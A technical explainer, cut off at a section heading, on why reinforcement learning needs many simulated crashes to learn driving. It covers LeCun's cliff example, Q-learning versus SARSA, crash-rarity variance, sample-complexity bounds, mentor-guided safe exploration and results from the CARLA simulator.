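# Why reinforcement learning needs so many crashes to learn to drive in simulation, and what that means for safety-critical training

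## The claim that a learning car must drive off the cliff thousands of times

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a machine learning method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo used it to beat the best Go player in the world. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) pointed out that an RL program has to make mistakes while it improves, which is harmless in a board game but could be fatal in a car. Engineers can let the program make these mistakes in a simulator, which imitates a car and its surroundings. They then have to ask how many mistakes the training takes and whether what the program learns still works on a real road.

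Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has for years used the example of a car driving beside a cliff to argue that RL needs far too many trials. A human driver knows without trying it that turning right will send the car over the edge. According to LeCun, an RL program that starts with no knowledge has to drive off the cliff to find out, and then has to do it again thousands of times.

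### How the numbers changed from one telling to the next

An early version of the claim gives the most exact number. In O'Reilly's online edition of *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, LeCun says that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing into anything, whereas a car using current RL methods "will have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times" before it learns. About a year later, in *Learning From Observation*, a DeepLearning.AI essay looking ahead to 2020, he compares hours of practice and doesn't mention cliffs. He says people need 20 hours and RL algorithms need "millions of hours". Imitation learning, which copies recorded driving, needs hundreds of thousands of hours by his estimate.

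LeCun used the cliff example again in 2022, this time dividing the falls into stages. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022), he says that the program must fall thousands of times before it works out that falling is a bad idea, a few thousand more before it works out how to avoid falling, and a few million more before it can avoid it in every situation it meets. He is describing a "tabularized" learner with no model of the world, a condition that most retellings omit. The following month, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compared a teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive with millions of RL trials in virtual environments, but did not mention the cliff.

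LeCun was still using the example in January 2026. At an event in Davos, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a third-party summary of the conversation, he called RL "so inefficient" that a car learning from scratch would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times. In April he made the general point without the car. Brown University (2026) quotes him telling an audience there that almost none of today's "agentic" systems, meaning AI systems that take actions, can predict what their actions will lead to. By September he had changed the comparison. In Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese translation of his keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, he says a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours with hardly a crash, while billions of hours of recorded human driving have still not produced a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help. That is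 a criticism of imitation learning and has no bearing on how often an RL program crashes.

These numbers are illustrations. LeCun introduces the cliff to Fridman as an example he uses often, and neither the interview nor the essay cites an experiment for the driving figures. The figure for how long people take to learn also changes, from 15 hours to 20. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason not to quote 10,000 as a finding. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* comes close to doing so when it states as fact that an RL agent needs millions of miles of simulated driving, "crashing thousands of times over".

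In an August 2018 lecture, *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2018) cited measured figures for a different task, playing Atari video games. In tests on 57 games, most RL methods needed over 50 million frames, or 230 hours of play, to match human performance, and the best needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours. A year later, in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, LeCun (2019) compared those 83 hours with the 15 minutes he says a person needs, a ratio of about 330 to 1. For driving, even one million hours against 20 would be 50,000 to 1. Because the tasks differ, the smaller ratio does not refute the larger one, but it shows how far the driving figure goes beyond the evidence LeCun cited at the time. The Atari results are also now dated.

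### What happens in one simulated drive

Suppose a simulated car is at the start of a two-kilometre mountain road, with rock on its left and a drop on its right. The program receives an observation ten times per simulated second, giving the car's position along the road, speed, heading and distance from the edge (many real set-ups use camera images instead). It responds with an action, which sets the steering angle and the pressure on the accelerator or brake. The simulator computes where the car will be a tenth of a second later and returns a reward, say 1 point for each metre of progress and minus 100 for going over the edge. Each such step is called a transition and consists of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. An episode is one whole attempt, from the start line until the car finishes, falls or reaches a time limit.

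At 60 kilometres an hour, a complete run takes two minutes and yields 1,200 transitions. A run that ends in a fall after five seconds yields 50, of which only the last contains the reward of minus 100 and the other 49 look like ordinary progress.

The policy is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Many RL methods also learn a value estimate, a forecast of the total reward still to come from a given situation. They use this forecast to spread the blame for a fall over the steps that led to it. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the same problem in board games, where a player learns only at the end whether a sequence of moves was good. RL passes the result back to the individual moves and corrects value estimates that were too high or too low.

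In the simplest kind of RL the program keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every situation $s$ and action $a$. After each transition it corrects the relevant entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the next situation. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the entry, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A fall ends the episode, so there are no later rewards and the middle term drops out. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the entry for "beside the edge, steer right" starts at 0, the first fall takes it to −10, the second to −19 and the third to −27.1.

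A few falls are enough to give one entry a bad rating, but the total reaches thousands because the table has so many entries. If the road is divided into 100 stretches, with 10 headings and 5 speeds, there are 5,000 different situations right beside the edge. A fall in one of them doesn't change the ratings for the other 4,999, because the table doesn't link similar stretches of cliff. Ratings for earlier steps are also slow to change. If the car arrives at the edge too fast to turn, every steering angle ends in a fall, but the formula rates the previous step using only the best-rated action available at the edge. The program therefore has to try each angle, and fall each time, before the previous step's rating begins to drop.

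The program also has to explore, which means trying actions it does not currently rate best in order to learn about them. Without exploration, it might keep crawling along the rock face and never learn that the middle of the road is faster. But a program that picks a random action on 5 per cent of its steps will sometimes steer right when it is beside the drop, even after the table has marked that action as bad. This makes LeCun's stages fairly concrete. The program can record a bad entry in the table before it reliably avoids the cliff, and avoiding cliffs on roads it has never driven is much the hardest stage.

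So thousands of falls is plausible for a learner with a table and no other knowledge, though a program that soon learns to keep left will never visit most of those 5,000 situations. A neural network can apply what it learned on one stretch of cliff to another that looks similar, sometimes wrongly, so arithmetic on a table does not predict how many falls it will need. That number can only be found by counting, and it will depend on the road, the method and the standard that the car has to reach.

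### Three ways to learn the same road

The drive above is an example of model-free learning, in which the program learns from rewards what to do without learning to predict what will happen next. Unless someone has built a warning into the reward or the starting policy, the program first learns about the drop by going over it.

Learning with a world model adds a learned predictor, which takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts the next situation (LeCun and Manyika describe this as "state, action, next state"). The program can then use the predictor to test turning right and reject that action, provided the predictor has learned from earlier data that a car falls when there is no ground under it.

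Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded human driving and needs no reward. The policy can learn without crashing, but recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of how to recover once a wheel has left the road.

LeCun uses the cliff example to criticize model-free learning and proposes world models as the remedy. His 2019 slides already describe a driving policy that practised inside a learned predictor of motorway traffic. He accepts that people learn to drive quickly because they bring background knowledge to the lesson, and he tells Fridman that infants pick up most of that knowledge by watching. The teenager's 20 hours therefore leave out some 17 years of earlier experience, such as seeing things fall, which the RL program lacks. This makes the comparison lopsided as a test of learning rules, though it reasonably describes what an engineer faces when starting a program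 from zero.

### Experience, catastrophes and cost

"Ten thousand falls" is a number of accidents and "millions of hours" is an amount of experience, but the two often appear in the same sentence. In NYU's *Yann LeCun on reinforcement learning, deep learning & self driving*, LeCun says that a machine would need "millions of trials, examples, and hours of practice causing many accidents". This wording suggests that the accidents follow from the amount of experience.

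The amount of experience is the number of transitions, or hours driven, that a learner uses to reach a given standard. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient when that number is small. The number of catastrophes is a separate count of outcomes that, outside a simulator, would be irreversible or too harmful to allow even once. Cost is the calendar time and the money spent on computers, vehicles and wages.

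In slides from 2018 and 2019, LeCun acknowledges that RL works in simple virtual worlds, which engineers can run faster than real time on many machines at once. He also warns that "Anything you do in the real world can kill you", and the real world can't be run faster than real time. One of his examples is an OpenAI robot hand that learned to handle a Rubik's cube over 10,000 years of simulation, which took far less real time. Similarly, a million hours of driving would take one real car 114 years without a stop, but a thousand simulators, each running at ten times real speed, would finish in 100 hours.

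An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Three teams each train a car to drive the same cliff road to the same standard. Team A uses a model-free learner in a simulator, at one cent per simulated hour. Team B uses a learner with a world model in a real car, with nobody inside, on a closed copy of the road. Each fall costs $50,000 and causes a week's delay. Team C also uses a real car, but a safety driver takes the wheel before the edge, and its learner needs far more practice. Both real cars drive 40 hours a week at $100 an hour.

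| | Experience | Falls | Calendar time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, simulator | 1,000,000 hours | 10,000, all simulated | about 4 days | $10,000 |
| Team B, real car, world model | 50 hours | 20 | about 21 weeks | about $1 million |
| Team C, real car, safety driver | 2,000 hours | 0 | 50 weeks | $200,000 |

Team A has the worst sample efficiency, by a factor of 500, and the most falls, but it finishes first and spends the least. Team B needs close to the number of hours a teenager does, but it wrecks 20 cars. Team C destroys nothing but takes almost a year. Team B's method would be the worst of the three for anyone who had to put a passenger in the car during training, even though a reader who saw only the first column would call it the solution to LeCun's problem.

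The rate of falls and the total number of falls can rank the two learners differently. Team A's car falls once every 100 hours and Team B's once every two and a half, so the crude learner looks 40 times safer per hour of driving, even though its total is 500 times higher. On a real road the total is what matters, because each fall wrecks a car and may kill someone. In a simulator, 10,000 falls cost a few dollars' worth of computing, and the danger comes later, when the policy first drives a physical car whose tyres, brakes and road surface differ from the simulated ones. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. If the gap is wide, Team A may have to let its car learn more on the real road, and its row of the table would not include those falls.

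## What theory says about learning to avoid rare disasters by trial and error

RL textbooks contain a version of LeCun's cliff that is small enough to work out by hand. A learner moves up, down, left or right on a grid 4 cells high and 12 cells wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. It loses 1 point for every move. If it moves into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start, where the same episode continues. The learner picks a direction at random on 10 per cent of its moves and takes the move it currently rates best on the rest.

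The agent loses 13 points on the shortest route, which goes one cell up, eleven to the right along the edge of the cliff and one down. It loses 15 if it walks one row further from the edge, and 17 if it uses the top row.

### Why two similar learners choose different paths

One learner uses Q-learning, the table method from the mountain road example. The other uses SARSA, whose update differs in a single term:

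$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the move that the learner actually makes next, random moves included. Q-learning uses the rating of the best next move instead, whatever the learner goes on to do. (The name SARSA lists the five items in the update: state, action, reward, next state, next action.)

Under Q-learning, the rating of a move into a cell on the edge ends up depending only on the number of steps left to the goal, because the best next move from that cell is never the one into the cliff. When a random move sends the learner over the edge, only the rating of "down" in that cell drops. Q-learning therefore settles on the 13-point route.

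Under SARSA, a random step over the edge also lowers the rating of the move that brought the learner to the edge cell. The learner moves at random on 10 per cent of steps, and one in four of those moves goes down, so at each edge cell it has a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 100 points. The average loss is 2.5 points per cell, or 25 points across all ten. Walking one row higher gives up only 2 points, so SARSA learns to keep away from the edge.

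Q-learning's route is the best one for a learner that makes no random moves, but this learner does make them. It gets past one edge cell with probability 0.975 and past all ten with probability 0.975 to the tenth power, so the share of crossings that end in a fall is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.224$$

With every rating in the table correct, the learner would still fall at this rate, about 224 times in 1,000 attempts, and more practice would not lower it.

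The calculation leaves out the first move, where a random step to the right also lands in the cliff. Including it raises the figure to 24 per cent. The calculation also ignores random moves to the left, which make the learner repeat an edge cell, and random moves up, which may take it off the edge for a while. It assumes that the share of random moves stays at 10 per cent, whereas engineers often reduce it as training goes on. If that share shrinks to zero, both learners end up on the edge path and stop falling, because moves in this grid always go in the chosen direction. On a real road, ice and gusts of wind would still push the car sideways even without random moves.

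A count of crashes during training therefore includes both falls from which the program learned something and falls that exploration caused after it had nothing left to learn. LeCun's "thousands" doesn't separate the two. Engineers can't simply leave out exploration, because the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that it keeps updating every action in every situation, including the step off the cliff. But they can waste fewer falls by using a variant called Expected SARSA, which replaces the single next move in the formula with an average over all four moves, weighted by how often the learner makes each. Once "down" has a very bad rating, that rating enters every later update without another fall.

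### One number for 250 decisions

A driving instructor who says "brake earlier next time" tells the student what went wrong and how to correct it. A learner that falls gets only a reward of −100, which doesn't show which action was at fault or what would have been better. The learner has to work out which earlier actions were to blame, a task researchers call the credit assignment problem.

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) calculate the number of decisions in a "double merge", where cars join a road from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. A car travelling at about 60 kilometres an hour takes 25 seconds to cover 300 metres of preparation and a 100-metre merging area. At ten decisions a second, an episode has 250 steps.

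Their method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network directly. After each episode it computes

$$\hat{\nabla} = R \sum_{t=1}^{250} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R$ is the total reward for the episode and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. The same $R$ multiplies all 250 terms. If the episode ended in a crash, the update pushes against all 250 actions, including perhaps 240 that were perfectly good. The good ones recover only because they also turn up in episodes that end well, so the method has to average over many episodes before the bad ones stand out.

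The noise in this estimate grows with the number of steps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce it in two ways. They subtract a baseline from $R$, roughly the usual reward in that situation, so that mainly unusual results change the policy. They also split driving into a hierarchy of choices, such as whether to change lane, whether to go or wait, and which cars to let through. Episodes of two or three seconds are then enough for the lower choices, which cuts the number of steps from 250 to between 20 and 30. The hierarchy comes from what engineers already know about merging, and this knowledge replaces some of the trials. The researchers tested the system in a simulator with proprietary software and data, and they describe the result as a demonstration that others can't reproduce.

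Learning with a table of ratings avoids penalizing all 250 steps for one crash, but the ratings for earlier steps are slow to change, as on the mountain road. The delay grows with the number of steps between the mistake and the crash.

### Similar dangers

Unlike the table in the mountain road example, a neural network can apply what it learns at one bend to other bends. It uses the same parameters to rate every situation, so an update after one crash changes all its ratings, sometimes wrongly.

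A more cautious learner would trust its experience only in situations very close to ones it has already met. The number of examples it needs then grows quickly with the number of features that describe a situation. If it needs an example in every tenth of each feature's range, one feature takes 10 examples, two take 100, and ten take 10 billion. Neural networks usually need far fewer because they find patterns that hold across very different situations, but nobody can tell in advance which dangers those patterns will cover.

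### A learner that stops crashing can forget why

A neural network's shared parameters allow it to generalise, but they can also cause it to forget what it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this forgetting in the deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A DQN stores its recent transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

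Early in training the buffer contains plenty of crashes. As the policy improves, crashes become rare and safer transitions replace the old crashes in the buffer. The network then keeps training on data without crashes, so nothing keeps its ratings of dangerous actions low. Those ratings can drift upwards until the policy takes a dangerous action and crashes again. Keeping all past experience only slows the process, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the samples. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't help either, because it has no effect once the crashes have left the buffer. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

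Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some random jitter. The reward each turn equals the position, so being higher up is better, but going past either end is fatal. Going left above some height and right below it solves the game. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with further training its policy collapsed into always moving right, which took the player over the top. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate levelled off when it should have fallen to zero.

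Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the "fear radius". It has separate stores for steps that led up to a catastrophe and steps that didn't, and half of each training batch comes from each store, so catastrophes never fade from its data. The fear model then lowers the target towards which the DQN moves its ratings:

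$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The learner now loses points for coming near the edge, several steps before any fall.

In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 steps and $\lambda = 40$, every learner with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, that radius was too small because five steps before the pole fell, it was already too late to save it. Some learners with that setting survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly, so the researchers raised the radius to 20. They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised scores and reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it raised scores but left the death rate about the same. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed,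 but the DQN with a fear model learned to cross. Showing an ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help.

These experiments used small networks in small games. The fear model has to be trained on catastrophes before it can predict them, so it can stop a learner from repeating them but doesn't prevent the first few.

The method's theorem is also hard to apply to a road. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in "danger states", from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. Then the penalty lowers the learner's average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.04. But on an ordinary two-lane road, a car is often within two seconds of oncoming traffic, which is 20 steps at ten decisions a second. If even a perfect driver spends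 half the journey in danger states, the theorem allows a loss of 20 on a scale that ends at 1, so it guarantees nothing. The method might still work, because the fear model learns from what actually came before a crash, and being near oncoming cars rarely leads to one. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the idea, drawing on psychological studies of how people acquire and lose fears.

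### When crashes become too rare to measure

In the textbook grid, the penalty for a fall equals the penalty for 100 ordinary moves. A shortcut that saved 5 moves would therefore be worth taking even if it caused a fall once in 25 crossings. A car needs a much larger penalty for a crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked out how such a penalty affects learning.

Suppose that an ordinary episode, such as an attempt to overtake, scores between −1 and 1, that a crash scores $-r$, and that a crash happens with probability $p$. Crashes lower the average score by $pr$. If $p$ is one in a million and $r$ is 1,000, crashes lower the average by a thousandth of a point, and a learner can gain more than that by overtaking aggressively. To keep the crash probability to $p$, engineers have to make $pr$ at least about 1, so the penalty $r$ must be at least $1/p$ and preferably much more.

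The variance of the score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average square. The average score cannot be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$, because ordinary episodes never score beyond −1 or 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

With $r = 1/p$, the first term is $1/p$ and the second is less than 4, so for small $p$ the variance is about $1/p$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one in a billion for $p$. The penalty is then a billion points and the standard deviation of the score is about 31,600, although nearly every episode scores between −1 and 1.

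The lengths of time below assume 25-second episodes like the double merge.

| Crash probability per episode | Episodes per crash, on average | Driving time per crash | Standard deviation of the score when $r = 1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 42 minutes | about 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 69 hours | about 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 289 days | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 792 years | about 31,600 |

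Estimating a learner's average score to within one point would take about a billion episodes in the last row, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take about 100 billion. Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

The table shows almost the opposite of the cliff example. A beginner that crashes once in 100 episodes gets a crash to learn from every 42 minutes, and crashes in a simulator do almost no harm. The learner runs short of crashes late in training, when it is already good but still has to become a thousand times better.

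Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any method that works by improving the average score needs at least $1/p$ episodes. This limit applies to a learner that encounters crashes at their natural rate. In a simulator, engineers can start an episode a second before a likely collision and penalize near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead move safety out of the reward. The learned part of their system chooses a speed, a lane position and which cars to let through, and a planner that doesn't learn turns these choices into a path under fixed rules, such as never leaving the road (an early case of the constrained methods covered in a later section). The car can then avoid crashes it has never had, as long as the planner correctly predicts where other cars will go.

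### Lower bounds from small tables

Theorists have also proved how much experience a learner needs when the problem fits in a table. Let there be $S$ situations and $A$ actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, any method needs on the order of

$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

transitions to find a policy whose total discounted reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and its cube is a million.

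The cliff grid has 37 cells in which the learner can choose among 4 moves, which makes 148 combinations of cell and move. For $\epsilon = 1$ the formula gives 148 million transitions. In the textbook's runs of 500 episodes, Q-learning finds the edge path in roughly 10,000 transitions. It needs far fewer than the formula gives because the cliff grid is an easy problem for its size, and the bound shows only that some problem with 148 combinations is that hard. Such a problem is typically one in which chance makes it very difficult to tell a good action from a bad one.

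For the mountain road, with 50,000 situations and 9 actions, the formula gives an even larger figure of 450 billion transitions, or about 1,400 years of driving. But the worst case in the proof allows every situation to be unrelated to every other, and one stretch of cliff road is much like the next, so this figure doesn't support LeCun's claim. With camera images, the number of possible situations is so large that the formula has no practical meaning.

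Driving could also be harder than the formula implies. The proof assumes that the learner sees everything relevant and that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that other drivers violate this assumption, since what they do next may depend on things the car can't observe. The bound also counts transitions, not crashes, and $\epsilon$ is an error in average reward. If the penalty for a crash is modest, a policy can be within $\epsilon$ of the best and still cause occasional fatal crashes.

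### Exploring everything when errors are permanent

The grid puts a fallen learner back at the start. Much of RL theory assumes a similar property called ergodicity, which means that the learner can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without ergodicity.

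They consider an agent that lives a single life with no resets and is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any world a computer program could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best still possible from its current situation. This is a weak demand, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone can in the trap. Even so, they prove that any event that stays within the agent's reach will eventually happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself, which for a capable machine would mean losing most of its abilities.

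The proof starts from the requirement that the agent be optimal in every computable world. Suppose an agent has overtaken on blind bends 50 times, with poor results, and gives it up for good. There is a computable world that agrees with everything the agent has seen, but in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent must be optimal in that world too, so it can't stop after 50 attempts, or after any other number. It therefore never stops retrying every course of action. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

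The theorem also assumes that, in the real world, no course of action brings close to the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Whether driving satisfies it depends on how engineers scale the reward. If every smooth and safe second earns the maximum, perfect driving violates the assumption. But this makes little difference for existing agents of this type, because Cohen and colleagues found that they all try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

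Driving on a real road meets the assumption that errors can be permanent, but driving in a simulator doesn't, because the simulator resets the car after each crash. The assumption a car maker can reject is the demand for optimality in every computable world. Nobody needs a car that would also do well in a world where the 51st blind overtake brings a great reward, and engineers can exclude such worlds before training begins. The theorem also describes an unlimited future and gives no crash rate for a training run of a certain length, so it can't support a figure such as 10,000 falls. Cohen and colleagues themselves use self-driving car crashes as an example of a problem that one might expect to disappear as AI advances, and argue that their result goes deeper. The theorem does rule out an agent that is sure to find the best policy whatever the world is like and is also sure to survive the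 search.

An agent can also decide that it has explored enough. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns half a point. Another earns nothing until some unknown date and a full point from then on, but that date may never come. The agent starts with a 1 in 2 probability that it never will. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing, that probability rises to 102 in 103, and another attempt is no longer worth giving up half a point. The agent stops trying, so if the second action later starts to earn points, the agent will never find out.

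### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or hands control to the mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

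They tested Mentee in a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave rewards, and others were traps that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves and fell into the traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The proof covers an idealised version that weighs up every computable world, which no real computer can do. It also guarantees only that the exploring is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs and they are wrong.

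*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the idealised reasoner and makes survival the objective. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all $T$ steps, which is its chance of surviving the whole period. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. Standard theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which allows any number of fatal errors if they are spread thinly enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's to shrink to zero.

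The first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that help in one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the sections never get a question, and there the agent guesses and is wrong half the time. Even if a wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster on average, 450,000 of them reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

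The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it, unless it asks the mentor instead. It asks at occasional random steps, and whenever the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The weighting makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As $T$ grows, both the gap in survival and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks the mentor go to zero.

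The distance check relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In words, using the mentor's answer from a similar situation $x'$ does little harm, and the harm shrinks as the situations become more similar. Next to a cliff, a few centimetres can separate safety from disaster, so $L$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

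Driving meets some of the conditions. A safety driver can serve as the mentor, as in Plaut and colleagues' example of a robotic vehicle with a human ready to take over. But they assume that the mentor answers at once. A human driver needs time to grasp the situation, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres every second. They also assume that the mentor always takes the same action in a given situation, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that even the same human driver doesn't always do the same thing.

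The biggest difficulty is the number of features. With $n$ features, the proven upper limit on the share of steps where the algorithm asks a question falls as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, apart from constants and logarithms. After a billion steps, or about three years of continuous driving, this factor is 3 per cent for one feature and 61 per cent for ten. Halving it would take 64 times as many steps with one feature, and more than 4 trillion times as many with ten. Because these are upper limits, the algorithm might do much better on a real road, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

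The 2024 model also has a limitation in that it compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent reaches, so a car that enters a bend much too fast is judged against a mentor who takes over at that speed and may not be able to save it either. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to worlds in which actions have permanent effects on later situations. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of questions both go to zero without resets.

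Without a mentor, the agent needs some other safe choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets it abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut proves that this can't work if every situation is far from familiar ones, but it does work if enough of them are close. The guarantee again weakens exponentially as features are added. For a car, abstaining would normally mean stopping, which is safe in an empty car park but can cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway.

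## Driving simulator experiments that measure how much experience is needed

Worst-case formulas don't show how much experience a driving program needs in practice. To find that out, researchers have to train one and count.

### Twelve days of trial and error against 14 hours of copying

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of how much experience RL needs to learn to drive. They built a free simulator of city streets with realistic graphics and used it to compare three driving systems. The modular system had separate parts for recognising the road, planning a path and steering. The imitation system copied recorded driving. The RL system learned from scratch, using camera images and a reward. All three received directions for each junction from a route planner.

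The RL driver's reward rose with speed and with progress towards the destination. It fell with collision damage and whenever the car strayed onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. An episode ended when the car arrived, hit something or ran out of time. Training lasted 10 million steps at ten steps per simulated second, or about 12 days of non-stop driving. The imitation driver trained on about 14 hours of recorded driving, a twentieth as much.

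In each test the car had to reach a destination within the time the trip would take at 10 kilometres an hour. It could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the attempt. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Modular | Imitation | RL | Imitation, new town and weather | RL, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 98 | 95 | 89 | 80 | 68 |
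| One turn | 82 | 89 | 34 | 48 | 20 |
| Any route, empty streets | 80 | 86 | 14 | 44 | 6 |
| Any route, with traffic | 77 | 83 | 7 | 42 | 4 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also report the average distance between collisions of each type. Combining these figures for the task with traffic in the training town gives one collision with a car, pedestrian or fixed object about every 240 metres for the RL driver, every 1.5 kilometres for the imitation driver and every 4.7 kilometres for the modular driver.

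The contest was more uneven than "12 days against 14 hours" suggests, because the driver trained on recordings had extra help. According to the paper's supplement, 80 per cent of the recordings came from an automated driver that had access to the exact positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. A human supplied the other 20 per cent, less than three hours. The researchers also nudged the steering at random while recording, so the data included recoveries, which recordings of careful drivers usually lack. The RL driver had no such help, and the simulator was too slow for the usual search for good settings, in which earlier researchers had tried 50 per task.

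Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped at 10 million steps because of the computation needed, at a time when RL researchers commonly trained for hundreds of millions. Their experiment shows how well this RL method did after 12 days of driving, but not how much experience it would have needed to drive well. Later systems that used RL did much better than 7 per cent. A year later, *CIRL* (2018) trained a policy by imitation first and then improved it with RL. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports that CIRL succeeded on 82 per cent of routes with traffic in the training town, and that its own RL agents succeeded on 95 to 100 per cent.

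### A simulator built for speed

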